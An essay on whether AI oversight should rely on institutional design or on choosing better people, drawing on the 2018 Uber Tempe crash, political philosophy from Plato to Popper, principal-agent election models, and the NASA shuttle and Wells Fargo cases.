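# Institutional design or better people: what AI governance should rely on

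## What is the choice between better institutions and better people?

When an organisation responsible for preventing harm fails to do so, people usually propose one of two remedies. One is to appoint someone better. The other is to redesign the job by changing what it rewards and punishes, what the person doing it can see, and whether reports of mistakes reach someone who can correct them. Philosophers have argued over the two since Plato. The same argument now recurs throughout AI governance, because companies and governments rely on people to check what AI systems do. Both sides can cite a 2018 road death in Arizona.

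On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Software was driving the car, and a woman in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The driver, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the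 probable cause. The police called the crash "entirely avoidable" and said the driver had been watching a television programme, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

The same investigation supports a quite different account, in which Uber's decisions contributed to the crash. By design, Uber's software left it to the driver to brake in an emergency to soften a collision. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB listed as contributing factors the company's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers, and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the drop in attention that occurs when a machine nearly always works. It described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of this complacency.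 Her licence, her experience and her knowledge of the system played no part in the crash, so a recruiter who checked them would presumably still have hired her. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

### The post and the person in it

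An operator, in the sense that matters for oversight generally, is a person who holds a post in a system of oversight: a reviewer, an auditor, a regulator, a director, a chief executive. The driver in Tempe was one. Institutional architecture means the incentives, information flows and feedback that shape what anyone in a given post will do. (It has nothing to do with the architecture of an AI model.)

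Incentives are the rewards and penalties that follow from conduct. Uber's car had a camera pointing at the driver, but a camera doesn't deter drivers who expect nobody to watch the footage. Information is what the operator can know in time to act on it, and Volvo's collision warning would have given the driver some. After the crash, Uber made the warning and the emergency braking available while its own software was driving. The NTSB judged that this reduced the risk, and it would do so no matter who sat in the driver's seat. Feedback is information about results that reaches the people who can correct the cause. If managers had learned each week how often drivers looked away, they could have shortened the shifts or put a second person in the car. Telling only the driver would have achieved less, because she didn't control shifts or staffing.

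Selection means improving results by changing who holds the post, through hiring, vetting, election or dismissal. In Tempe it would have meant dismissing the driver and looking for someone unusually good at concentrating. Sanctioning instead rewards or penalises whoever already holds the post. Political economists have built formal models of when each works better.

### From Plato to Popper

Plato made the classic case for selection. In the *Republic* he put philosophers in charge because he thought their knowledge of what is truly good would keep the city from decay and keep them incorruptible. He had reasons to distrust democracy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that as a young man he saw Athenian citizens follow demagogues into ill-advised campaigns that ended in defeat by Sparta, and then saw the restored democracy vote to execute Socrates. His argument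 is strong because if governing well takes knowledge that the people in office lack, redesigning the institutions will not supply it.

David Hume argued in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave with no aim but private interest, and arrange matters so that this interest leads him to serve the public. He considered this maxim true in politics although "false in fact", because of how people behave in groups. Honour restrains a person acting alone, but a party member can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps it. And because assemblies decide by majority, one in which most members follow self-interest acts as if it had no honest members. This second point gives reason to doubt that appointing one or two good directors would repair a board.

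Hume's historical examples support both sides. In *That Politics may be reduced to a Science* he granted that France was wretched under Henry III and transformed under Henry IV, though its form of government stayed the same. He contrasted this with Genoa, where the state was full of sedition while the Bank of St George, run by the same men, was managed with integrity for several ages. He reconciled the two cases by arguing that an absolute government depends heavily on who governs, whereas a free constitution has checks that make it the interest "even of bad men" to act for the public good. How much the person matters therefore depends partly on how the government is designed, which I think is the most useful idea in either essay. The cases are weak evidence, because the two Henrys ruled in different circumstances and running a bank is a different job from running a state.

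Among the American founders, Alexander Hamilton took the maxim directly from Hume, and James Madison worked out what it required in *The Federalist 51* (1788). Each branch of government needs the constitutional means to resist the others, and its members need personal motives for using them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. He described this as making up for "the defect of better motives", and he considered such devices "auxiliary precautions", secondary to the government's dependence on the people.

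Madison still thought selection mattered. In the same essay, he exempted judges from the rule that each branch should draw its members separately from the people. He reasoned that judging takes unusual qualifications, so judges should be chosen by whatever method best secures them, and that permanent tenure soon ends a judge's dependence on whoever made the appointment. Thirteen days later, he argued in *The Federalist 57* (1788) that a constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom to discern the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. Frequent elections serve both ends, because voters choose their representatives, who know they will face the voters again. Madison thought gratitude and pride also tie representatives to the people, but would be "very insufficient" without elections.

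Immanuel Kant went further than either. In a note to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he attacked Alexander Pope's couplet claiming that the best-administered government is the best one. Kant replied that good rulers prove nothing about a form of government. Titus and Marcus Aurelius governed Rome admirably, but their successors were Domitian and Commodus, whom a good constitution would have excluded because their unfitness was known early enough. He also claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they could reason. Each devil wants laws for his own protection but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets these selfish inclinations against one another, so that in public the devils behave as if they had none. Kant wanted rulers to let philosophers speak in public, which is a form of feedback, but he did not want philosophers to be kings because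 he thought holding power corrupts judgment.

The proviso about reason is a large one, because it assumes that Kant's selfish devils never lose concentration. The investigators in Tempe found that the driver was distracted rather than malicious, and had stopped attending to a task that rarely needed her. Setting one interest against another does little to prevent that kind of lapse, and a warning chime might do more.

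Karl Popper's version covers incompetence as well as wickedness. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that Plato had misled political philosophy by asking who should rule. That question leads to answers nobody could oppose, such as "the best" or "the wisest", and does not address what happens when the choice goes wrong. Popper proposed asking how institutions can limit the damage that bad or incompetent rulers do. Classicists accused him of misreading Plato, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that they exposed errors in his scholarship, but his proposal does not depend on his reading of Plato.

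For states, Popper's answer was democracy, which he defined as any system in which the ruled can get rid of the government without bloodshed. Dismissal is a kind of selection, so his remedy is in effect an institution for undoing bad selections. He also thought it as impossible to rely only on institutions as to rely only on persons. He compared institutions to fortresses, which must be "well designed and manned". He wrote that democracy offers a framework for reform but "cannot provide reason", which concedes a good part of Plato's case.

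### Three claims that people run together

Those who favour institutional remedies can mean any of three things, and evidence bears on them differently.

The boldest claim is that people do not matter, so the results will be the same whoever holds the post. To refute it, we need only find successive holders of one post, under unchanged rules, whose results differ by more than luck. Henry III and Henry IV of France would be an example if nothing else in the country had changed between their reigns. Kant's remark about a nation of devils comes closest to this view, but Hume and Popper plainly rejected it, as did Madison in *The Federalist 57*.

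A more modest claim is that people matter but institutions are easier to change. The answer could differ between hospital staff and heads of state. Testing the claim requires finding out how much results vary between people in the same post, how well those who appoint them can spot the difference beforehand, and how hard it is to change the rules compared with changing the staff. If a company can tell careful reviewers from careless ones with an hour-long test, but would need years to renegotiate its pay system, the claim is false for that company.

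Another claim is that institutions must work even when selection fails. This is a rule for designers, like Hume's maxim about knaves, so a run of excellent appointees does not refute it, just as years without a fire do not refute the case for fire exits. Popper was inclined to believe that rulers have rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, but he insisted that his argument did not rest on that opinion. Evidence can still count against applying the rule in a particular place, because a safeguard may not work or may make people worse. Payments, penalties and monitoring can weaken a person's own motives for doing the job well, an effect known as crowding out. If that effect is large, rules written for knaves could do more harm than the knaves would have. Even so, this seems the most defensible of the claims, partly because it is modest and compatible with choosing appointees very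 carefully, as Popper himself recommended.

### Why the person gets the blame

Observers tend to explain what someone does by that person's character and to underrate the situation. The psychologist Lee Ross named this the fundamental attribution error in 1977. In an experiment from the same year, Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz randomly assigned students to be quizmaster or contestant and had the quizmasters write hard questions from their own knowledge, which would make almost anyone look clever. The contestants and onlookers knew how the quiz worked but still rated the quizmasters as more knowledgeable.

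Failures of oversight invite the same mistake. The footage from Tempe shows the driver's eyes, but not the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking. Law can push in the same direction. Insurance Journal reported that prosecutors had said Uber was not criminally liable, while the police were still investigating. Under its regulations the NTSB does not assign fault, but its format calls for a "probable cause", and it put the driver there and the company under "contributing". The human-factors site Visual Expert objected that this "points the finger" at her. That seems to me a fair complaint about emphasis, but her conduct is still relevant because the finding about an attentive driver stands. Either a different driver or a different braking design might have saved the pedestrian.

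The line between person and post is also less clear than the argument assumes. Hiring rules, elections and probation periods are all institutions, and each works by changing who ends up in the post. Popper made this point against Plato when he argued that a state that relies on wise leaders needs an institution to find and train them, a task he thought no institution could do. One way to keep the terms usable is to call a reform selection if it brings in a different person under the same rules, and architectural if it changes the pay, warnings or consequences for the same person. A new hiring rule changes the architecture for the recruiter and improves the post being filled through selection.

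### The operators in AI oversight

Three groups of people hold the most important posts in overseeing AI. Reviewers check what a system has produced or is about to do, such as a block of code or a decision on a benefit claim. Of the three, their position is most like that of the driver in Tempe, because they see long stretches of acceptable output and an occasional serious error. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

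Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Their leaders, the directors and chief executives, decide what to build and when to release it. These leaders are few, and Hume's remark about absolute governments applies where little restrains them. The formal power to dismiss them may be a weaker restraint than it appears. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days.

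The remaining group consists of external auditors, who check a developer's safety claims and controls, and regulators. They work less directly with the AI system than anyone else, and they have to rely on the companies they oversee for much of what they know about it.

What one group of operators does becomes part of the architecture in which the next group works. Each group had a counterpart in the Tempe crash: the driver, Uber's management, and the Arizona Department of Transportation, whose oversight of testing the NTSB found insufficient. The national road safety regulator had published three versions of its guidance on automated vehicles, but none gave a way to evaluate a self-driving system. Uber's managers therefore worked under weak outside checks, and their decisions determined what the driver could see and what the car would do if she looked away.

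## When should selection work better than sanctions?

An employer filling an oversight post cannot see what kind of person each candidate is, a problem economists call adverse selection, and cannot fully observe what the person does once in the job, which they call moral hazard. For example, a reviewer who approves every AI-written code change unread can have the same record as one who reads them all, until something breaks.

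Adverse selection can leave an employer worse off than picking names at random, because unsuitable people may want the job more. In *Bad politicians*, Caselli and Morelli (2004) offered a theory in which less able people are keener to seek office because they would earn less elsewhere, and less honest people are keener because they would gain more from being in office. Voters may then have few good candidates. A company hiring safety auditors could face the same shortage if auditors could trade leniency for favours.

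Selection and sanctions can partly substitute for each other, although selection seems the natural answer to adverse selection and sanctions to moral hazard. An honest appointee needs little watching, and a large enough penalty will make a dishonest one behave. The choice therefore depends on how much money and effort each takes and how well it works in a given post. Political economists have studied this choice mainly in elections, where the main sanction is voting someone out.

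### How the agency model works

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, James Fearon (1999) defined one person (the agent, in economists' terms) as accountable to another (the principal) if the agent is understood to have a duty to act on the principal's behalf and the principal has the power to reward or punish the agent. This definition covers chief executives and boards as well as politicians and voters.

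In *Paying Politicians*, the economist Timothy Besley set out a simple version of the agency model. A politician can serve at most two terms and makes one decision in each. The right decision depends on circumstances that only the politician can see. A proportion π of candidates are "congruent", meaning they want what voters want and always decide accordingly. The rest are "dissonant" and gain a private benefit from deciding wrongly, perhaps because of their own preferences or a bribe. The size of this benefit varies from term to term. Voters can't see the politician's type. They see only whether the result was good for them, and then they keep the politician or draw a replacement from the pool.

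Nobody can win a third term, so a dissonant politician in a second term always takes the private benefit. In the first term, taking it means losing office, while behaving well brings a second term. That second term is worth E in pay and prestige plus μ, the average private benefit the politician expects to take during it. The politician discounts this later reward by a factor β, and so behaves well in the first term if the private benefit available then is no larger than β(μ + E). Because μ raises this threshold, the prospect of misbehaving later helps keep a dissonant politician honest now.

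If a fraction π of candidates are congruent and always deliver good results, and dissonant politicians behave well in a fraction λ of first terms, then a newcomer of unknown type delivers a good result with probability φ = π + (1 − π)λ. A good result is an imperfect signal because either type can produce it. By Bayes' rule, a politician who has delivered one is congruent with probability π/φ. For example, if 60% of candidates are congruent and the others behave well 20% of the time, 68% of first terms go well, and a politician who has had a good one is congruent with a probability of about 88%. Only dissonant politicians deliver bad results, so voters dismiss any politician who does.

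### One decision has to do two jobs

Now suppose the pay rises, so that dissonant politicians have more to lose and behave well in 40% of first terms. Voters then get a good first term 76% of the time. But a good first term is weaker evidence of character, because more dissonant politicians produce one, and the chance that a re-elected politician is congruent falls to 79%. More dissonant politicians therefore reach a second term, when nothing restrains them. Besley calls the improvement in conduct the incentive effect and the loss of information a selection effect.

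If the pay rises again and dissonant politicians behave well 60% of the time, a newcomer would deliver a good result with a probability of 84%, but a politician who has already delivered one would do so again with a probability of only 71%. Voters would then do better to dismiss someone who did exactly what they wanted, and dissonant politicians who foresee this have no reason to behave well. In Besley's model, voters will reelect politicians who deliver good results only while φ² is no greater than π. With a pool that is 60% congruent, at most about 77% of first terms can go well.

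Voters must use the same vote to reward what the incumbent did and to choose who will act next, and these aims can call for different decisions. Fearon argued that if all candidates were identical, voters would lose nothing by replacing one with another, so they could enforce any standard they liked. But once candidates differ even slightly, voters who look ahead will choose whoever they expect to do better. They will keep an able incumbent who has been lazy, and the incumbent knows it. A company board that has threatened to dismiss a talented chief executive has much the same problem, since carrying out the threat would hurt the company too.

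Boards have an advantage over voters because they can cut a bonus without dismissing anyone, which lets them punish conduct and choose personnel separately. Besley points out that politics almost never uses performance pay, and his reasons also apply to oversight. It is hard to define what a politician ought to achieve in terms that nobody can game, and rewarding the tasks that are easiest to measure draws effort away from others that may matter more.

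Raising the value of office still leaves voters better off in Besley's basic model, before counting the cost of the pay, because the gain in first-term conduct outweighs the later loss from keeping worse people. But this result depends on the set-up. In the lecture *Political Agency and Public Finance*, which draws on joint work by Besley and Michael Smart, a bad politician can pretend that public services cost more than they do and pocket the difference. If voters become more likely to learn the true cost, pretending becomes less worthwhile, so some bad politicians instead take as much as they can in the first term and lose the election. Discipline gets worse but selection gets better, so voters may gain or lose overall. In this model, the only kind of transparency that always helps voters is information about candidates' past records, because it improves the pool before anyone takes office.

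Strict incentives can make it harder or easier to tell who is good. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) models politicians who do not know their own quality and whose results depend on quality, effort and luck. When all politicians work harder, voters learn less about quality if the extra effort narrows the gap between what strong and weak politicians achieve, and more if it widens the gap. In the paper's example, a politician with a good civil service relationship counts as high quality. Time spent monitoring civil servants narrows the gap because it helps most where the relationship is poor. Time spent designing an ambitious reform widens it because the reform achieves most where civil servants will work hard to carry it out. For external auditors of AI developers, a compulsory checklist would probably make strong and weak auditors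 look alike, while more time for open-ended investigation would probably make them easier to tell apart.

Ashworth and colleagues also proved that the same rules can support more than one stable pattern of behaviour, with politicians working harder in one than in another. Which pattern occurs can depend on what politicians and voters expect of each other, so the rules alone may not be enough to predict conduct.

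Predictions from models of this kind could show which problem dominates in a particular organisation. In Besley's model, second-term politicians behave better on average than newcomers because voters have already removed some of the worst. *Political accountability under moral hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2025) considers the case where the only problem is getting politicians to work. Under the best re-election rule for voters, first-term politicians are among the hardest-working because they are among the most likely to lose their seats. An employer could likewise compare new and long-serving reviewers, though experience would also improve the long-serving reviewers' results.

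### When careful choice is the better investment

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge made the general case for selection in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008). A principal who relies on sanctions assumes that the agent's interests conflict with their own. If a candidate already wants what the principal wants, and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, the principal can appoint that person and do relatively little monitoring. The more likely such candidates are to exist, the more sense it makes to put effort into choosing the agent before the appointment.

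Mansbridge thinks selection is efficient when agents face decisions nobody can predict, are hard to monitor, and must act flexibly. Good penalties are hard to write under these conditions because a rule has to specify in advance what counts as failure, and an overseer who faces an unforeseen problem may have to depart from the rule to solve it. In Mansbridge's model, representatives selected this way still account for themselves by explaining their reasons to constituents and discussing them.

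By these criteria, the Tempe driver's job was poorly suited to selection, because her task was always the same and a camera was already filming her. The head of a frontier developer who must decide whether to release a model with unfamiliar abilities comes much closer to Mansbridge's description. But that person may also have a large financial stake in the release, and then the argument's premise of a shared objective does not hold.

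A verifiable reputation is also hard to earn where work is hard to monitor. The evidence would have to come from another job with visible results, and people who are honest in that job may be less so when others cannot see the results. Perhaps for this reason, Mansbridge treats the motives behind selection and sanctions as always mixed in the 2009 version of her article. Her case seems strongest for posts whose holders have done similar work in public, such as a regulator with a long record in another industry.

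### The kind of reward affects who applies

Employers can also influence selection without judging candidates. In *Selection and the Currency of Reward* (1996), a chapter in a book edited by Robert Goodin, Geoffrey Brennan argued that virtue is a resource people have in different amounts, and that society should put those with the most where it does the most good. The form of a job's reward can help sort people this way. Dennis Coates's 1998 review of the book gives the example of academic posts, where universities would rather attract people who love scholarship than people who mainly want money. A safety team might offer time for independent research instead of a higher salary, which would appeal more to people who care about the research. Brennan warned that such perks can cost more than the better applicants are worth.

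In Besley's model, by contrast, raising pay improves the average quality of the candidate pool. Dissonant people already want office for the private benefits, so a higher salary mostly draws in congruent people who would otherwise have taken better-paid work elsewhere. Besley concedes that the result reverses if public-spirited people enjoy serving so much that they would come anyway. Higher pay would then attract mainly the others, and there could be a case for paying as little as possible. We cannot tell from theory alone which case applies to AI auditors, but economists have run field experiments on how pay affects applicants in other jobs.

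In a later assessment of Besley's work, Brennan asked whether selecting for competence depends on first solving the problem of motivation. Expert auditors, for example, are better than novices at finding faults, but they are worse than novices if they want to hide them.

### One hundred overseers

To see how selection and sanctions interact, suppose that 100 people oversee AI systems and each finds a fault that the developer would rather not hear about. Sixty are conscientious and always report it. The other 40 report it only if the expected penalty for silence is greater than what they would personally lose by speaking up, and these losses are spread evenly from 0 to 5.

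The penalty for silence is 10, and auditors detect 10% of the faults that overseers keep quiet about, so the expected penalty is 1. Eight of the 40 have a cost below that, so they report, and the total is 68. If better audits raise the detection rate to 30%, the expected penalty becomes 3, 24 of the 40 report, and the total is 84.

Alternatively, the employer could screen candidates with a test that passes 90% of conscientious people and 50% of the rest. Out of 100 candidates, 54 conscientious people and 20 others would pass, so about 73% of those appointed would be conscientious. With the original weak audits, about 78 in every 100 appointees would report. Combining the test with stronger audits would raise that to about 89.

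| Reports per 100 overseers | 10% detection | 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 68 | 84 |
| Screening | 78 | 89 |

Screening adds about ten reports when audits are weak, only five when they are strong, and none at a detection rate of 50%, where everyone already reports. The two remedies overlap because both produce reports from people who would otherwise stay silent.

Better audits outperform screening in this table only because the improvement in detection is so large. Raising detection from 10% to about 23% would achieve as much as screening, so an employer should compare the price of that increase with the price of the test. To fill 100 posts using the test, the employer would have to screen about 135 people and would turn away eight conscientious ones.

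The example also reproduces the loss of information in Besley's model. Suppose the employer promotes only people who reported a fault, and moves them to a post where nobody can check their work. Under weak audits, 60 of the 68 people who reported are conscientious, so 88% will go on reporting after promotion. Under strong audits, 60 of the 84 who reported are conscientious, so only 71% will. An organisation that fills its least supervised posts from its most supervised ones should therefore expect some of the people it promotes to stop reporting faults.

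If nobody could ever detect a concealed fault afterwards, the expected penalty would be zero however large the fine, and only the 60 conscientious people would report. Only screening would then help, raising the number who report to 73. This is the extreme version of Mansbridge's hard-to-monitor case. It may apply to some AI systems, if the harm appears years later or nobody can trace it to a particular decision. The employer would still need a reason to believe that the screening test works, and could not get one by checking the test against results in the same job.

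Stricter audits may also change the people being audited. In the same book as Brennan's chapter, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that tough new penalties can make people who complied out of habit start to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of complying, though he accepted that this needed testing. Besley and Ghatak have modelled workplaces in which the reward structure gradually changes how common each kind of motivation is. Experiments on crowding out test whether such effects occur.

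The example can at least show how much crowding out would offset the benefit of audits. With 30% detection, fewer than 68 people would report only if the conscientious share fell from 60% to below 20%, so strong audits can increase reporting despite considerable crowding out. Weak audits are much easier to offset. If the employer raised detection only from 10% to 15%, losing six of the 60 conscientious people would cancel the whole benefit. Relying on audits is also risky because they may not last. If the conscientious share had fallen to 20% and a budget cut then returned detection to 10%, only 36 people in 100 would report.

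### Users who trust or check

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model AI developers and the people who use their products. A developer can build a safe system, which costs extra, or an unsafe one, which brings a penalty from outside. A user and a developer interact for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the system and some never do. Others check what the developer did in each round and stop using the system if it was unsafe. Some users check every round until they have seen several safe ones in a row, then check only occasionally, while others become similarly fixed in their distrust. The paper defines trust as checking less often, so an observer could measure it.

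In the main simulations, the user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 per round from adoption, less 0.5 if it makes the system safe. If the user never checks, the developer earns 3.5 per round by being safe and 3.9 by being unsafe, after a penalty of 0.1. If the user always checks, an unsafe developer loses the customer after one round and averages only 0.39 per round. Checking therefore deters unsafe development much more than this small penalty does. But checking also lowers the user's payoff, so users who never check do better as long as developers are safe.

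In the model, strategies spread as people copy whoever is doing well, and in the long run developers build unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, or safe systems that many people use. The safe outcome, in which everyone adopts and nobody checks, is stable only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. Wide use of unsafe systems can last if the penalty is smaller than that cost and an unsafe system still benefits its users somewhat. Where unsafe systems do net harm, the outcome in which nobody adopts is stable whatever the penalty, because a developer without customers has no reason to pay for safety. A strict law passed after users have abandoned the market might therefore fail to bring them back.

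The cost of checking affects the outcome. In one set of simulations with the penalty at 0.1, all developers became safe when checking cost little. When it cost 0.5 per round, users repeatedly grew lax, were exploited by developers, and became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, both safety and adoption collapsed. Bashir and colleagues conclude that low-cost monitoring and strong penalties are both necessary to stabilise the good outcome. Their simulation complicates this, since low-cost checking kept developers safe with a penalty only a fifth as large as the cost of safety.

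A separate version, in which users and developers learned by trial and error, gave somewhat more hopeful results. Occasional experimentation kept some checkers in the population, and a few were enough to make unsafe development unprofitable. At a checking cost of 2, 56% of developers were still safe when agents tried a random strategy 10% of the time, but developers ended up unsafe when agents did so only 1% of the time.

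The model supports measures that make AI systems easier to check, such as published audits and standard documentation. It cannot show whether better people would help, because every developer in it follows whichever strategy benefits it most, so none can be selected for being conscientious. The authors acknowledge other simplifications: regulators appear only as a fixed penalty, and everyone within each group is alike and equally likely to meet anyone in the other. They also leave out incidents that only some people can see. In practice a developer usually knows far more about its system than a user can discover, so real checks would catch less.

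Formal models can show which quantities matter, but not how large they are. Nobody has measured what share of AI overseers would report a fault if doing so would harm their own interests, or what penalty would outweigh the profit from an early release. These models also assume that people weigh the temptation to misbehave against the penalty, so they leave out lapses of attention like the one in Tempe. They fit an executive deciding whether to release a system better than they fit a reviewer checking the nine-hundredth item of the day.

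## When has replacing people left the problem in place?

Formal models don't show how much replacing staff achieves in practice. Some organisations have come close to testing this, because they replaced people after a failure but left the jobs mostly unchanged. Investigators have documented two such cases in detail, at the US space agency NASA and the bank Wells Fargo.

### The same mistake at NASA

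The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts that the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or retired early. Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home. By then NASA had new administrators, and control of the White House and Congress had changed.

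The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the decisions that led to the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The shuttle's designers had not expected O-rings to erode or foam to fall off, so the first instance of each violated the specifications. But after engineers judged that the shuttle could tolerate the damage and the flight returned safely, the next instance looked normal. Over the years, they accepted more damage. Managers also lowered the official status of both problems. NASA closed the O-ring joint's entry in its problem-reporting system the month before Challenger's last launch. After a large piece of foam damaged a booster in October 2002, managers let the deadline for a fix slip until after Columbia's flight.

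Different people then reacted in much the same way when engineers warned of danger. In 1986 the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, answered a recommendation to delay the launch by repeating the reasons for earlier flights. In 2003 Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, kept describing foam as a maintenance matter. She was also due to manage launch integration for the next mission, which a long inquiry might have delayed. Both times the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally asked for proof that it was safe. Managers rejected a request from Columbia's engineers for pictures of the damaged wing, partly because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels.

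The board concluded that NASA could not solve its problems "simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel". It added in a note that dismissals have great symbolic value and can give the false impression that the trouble is over. The board still held individuals responsible for their actions.

NASA is a poor test of replacing people alone, though, because besides moving a few managers, the agency set up new systems for tracking faults, brought astronauts into management and created a safety office at headquarters. The commission on the Challenger accident had wanted that office to have direct authority over all safety staff. According to Vaughan, NASA instead left safety staff at each centre reporting to the centre's director and funded by the activities they were checking. Budget cuts later shrank the safety workforce again. Institutional reform therefore failed too, at least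 as NASA carried it out. Someone who favours choosing better people could say that better leaders would have protected the safety office, but Vaughan argues that NASA's leaders had limited room to do so because the White House and Congress set the budgets and approved the goals.

Her account and the board's are not independent, since she worked on its staff and had published a book on Challenger in 1996. The long gap between the accidents is also weak evidence of whether the reforms worked for a while. There were 87 safe flights between the two accidents. If every flight had a 1% chance of disaster, 87 in a row would succeed about 42% of the time.

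### Five thousand dismissals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo replaced people on a much larger scale. Between January 2011 and March 2016 it dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations, which included opening accounts without customers' permission. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the bank's independent directors traces the misconduct to sales targets and pressure from managers to meet them. The bank kept the targets until September 2016.

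Each year's target was higher than the previous year's sales. Those sales included many accounts that customers didn't need, so staff had to open even more of them to show growth. Managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Employees could be fired for cheating, but many believed they could also be fired for missing the target.

A manager in the bank's internal investigations group had described this problem in August 2004. Cases of staff gaming the targets had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager suggested that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the targets, and reported that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people for cheating after revising their incentives. The directors found no evidence that this advice reached Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail bank.

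Wells Fargo kept dismissing employees it caught in sales misconduct. Dismissals and resignations over such misconduct rose from 61 in the second quarter of 2007 to 447 in the last quarter of 2013. Better detection could explain some of the increase, but the quality of sales was also falling. Customers put more than a trivial sum into about 90% of new accounts in 2005, but less than 80% in 2012. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank was firing about 1% of its retail staff a year for sales misconduct, he took the figure as proof that the vast majority behaved properly. The directors thought the bank had mistaken the misconduct for the cause of the problem when it was an effect.

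Ordinary turnover strengthens their case. Annual turnover in the retail bank was at least 30% every year from 2011 to 2015. If the leavers had come evenly from the whole workforce, only about 17% of the original staff would have remained after five years. The actual share was probably higher, because the bank was probably refilling the same junior posts repeatedly. Even so, it was replacing far more people than it fired for cheating, and allegations of misconduct kept rising until the end of 2013.

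The choice of senior managers still mattered. Shelley Freeman, a regional president known for intense sales pressure, ran Los Angeles until 2009. During her tenure, the city's new accounts were of lower quality than the retail bank's average. They were consistently better than average under her successor, although bankers there still committed a great deal of fraud. Freeman moved to Florida, where by September 2012 customers had funded about 71% of new accounts, compared with 77% across the retail bank. Florida's rate may already have been low when she arrived, but the pattern in Los Angeles suggests that a regional manager could increase or reduce the harm caused by the same national targets.

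Misconduct fell after 2013, when a newspaper exposed it. The bank began monitoring staff more closely and raising its targets more slowly at about the same time, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each change helped. Stumpf resigned, and the board fired five senior retail executives for cause, including Tolstedt. That makes more sense than firing branch staff, because these executives had set, enforced or defended the targets, and replacing them could change the system that everyone below them worked under. Blaming executives helped the directors protect their own reputations, though they admitted that they should have pressed harder for a change of leadership.

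### Removing the riskiest people early

Wells Fargo waited until it caught someone, but an employer might do better by predicting who will cause trouble and removing them first. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020) tested this idea in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, using a simulation based on Chicago Police Department data. They ranked officers by predicted risk and replaced the riskiest 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking.

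If the department had done this at the end of officers' probation, complaints about the use of force would have fallen by 6% over the next ten years, according to Freethink's *It's not enough to remove "bad apples" from police forces*. Waiting to rank officers on their first five years of complaints would have raised the reduction to 16%. The 6% figure implies that the officers removed after probation would have attracted only about 16% of future complaints, if their replacements attracted an average number.

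Misconduct can look concentrated in a few people in hindsight even when nobody could have predicted which ones. Suppose 1,000 officers are alike, and each attracts an average of one complaint a year by chance. The unluckiest 100 would still account for about 30% of that year's complaints, but replacing them would not change the total expected the next year. A company that ranked its reviewers of AI output by the serious errors they missed in one quarter would have the same problem, especially if such errors were rare.

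Removing a very small number of people may be better value. In research on civil rights lawsuits against the Chicago police, summarised by the American Economic Association, the worst 1% of officers stood out, while most of the others differed little from officers with no allegations. Replacing those 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city over $6 million in payouts from 2009 to 2014. That is about $50,000 for each officer replaced, before the cost of finding and training a successor. This result is compatible with the one for all complaints about force because it covers only lawsuits that cost the city money.

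The simulation may also understate the effect of dismissals. It counts only the complaints that the removed officers would have attracted, but real dismissals could deter their colleagues or stop bad habits from spreading. In a city the size of Chicago, even a 6% reduction could mean hundreds fewer complaints a year.

### New chief executives and better clerks

Replacing the person at the top might achieve more, since one appointment can affect thousands of staff. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2018) studied the chief executives of English public hospitals, partly by tracking hospitals' results as some chief executives moved between them. If a chief executive makes hospitals better, results should improve at each hospital that person joins. If a hospital's own circumstances matter more, its results should change little from one chief executive to the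 next.

A later version, *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, reported little evidence that top directors had any effect on their hospitals' performance, despite a policy that gave them more autonomy and rewarded them for meeting government targets. In a column for VoxEU, the three economists noted that the hospitals had 4,500 employees on average, and contrasted them with schools and other small organisations, where giving managers more power has improved results.

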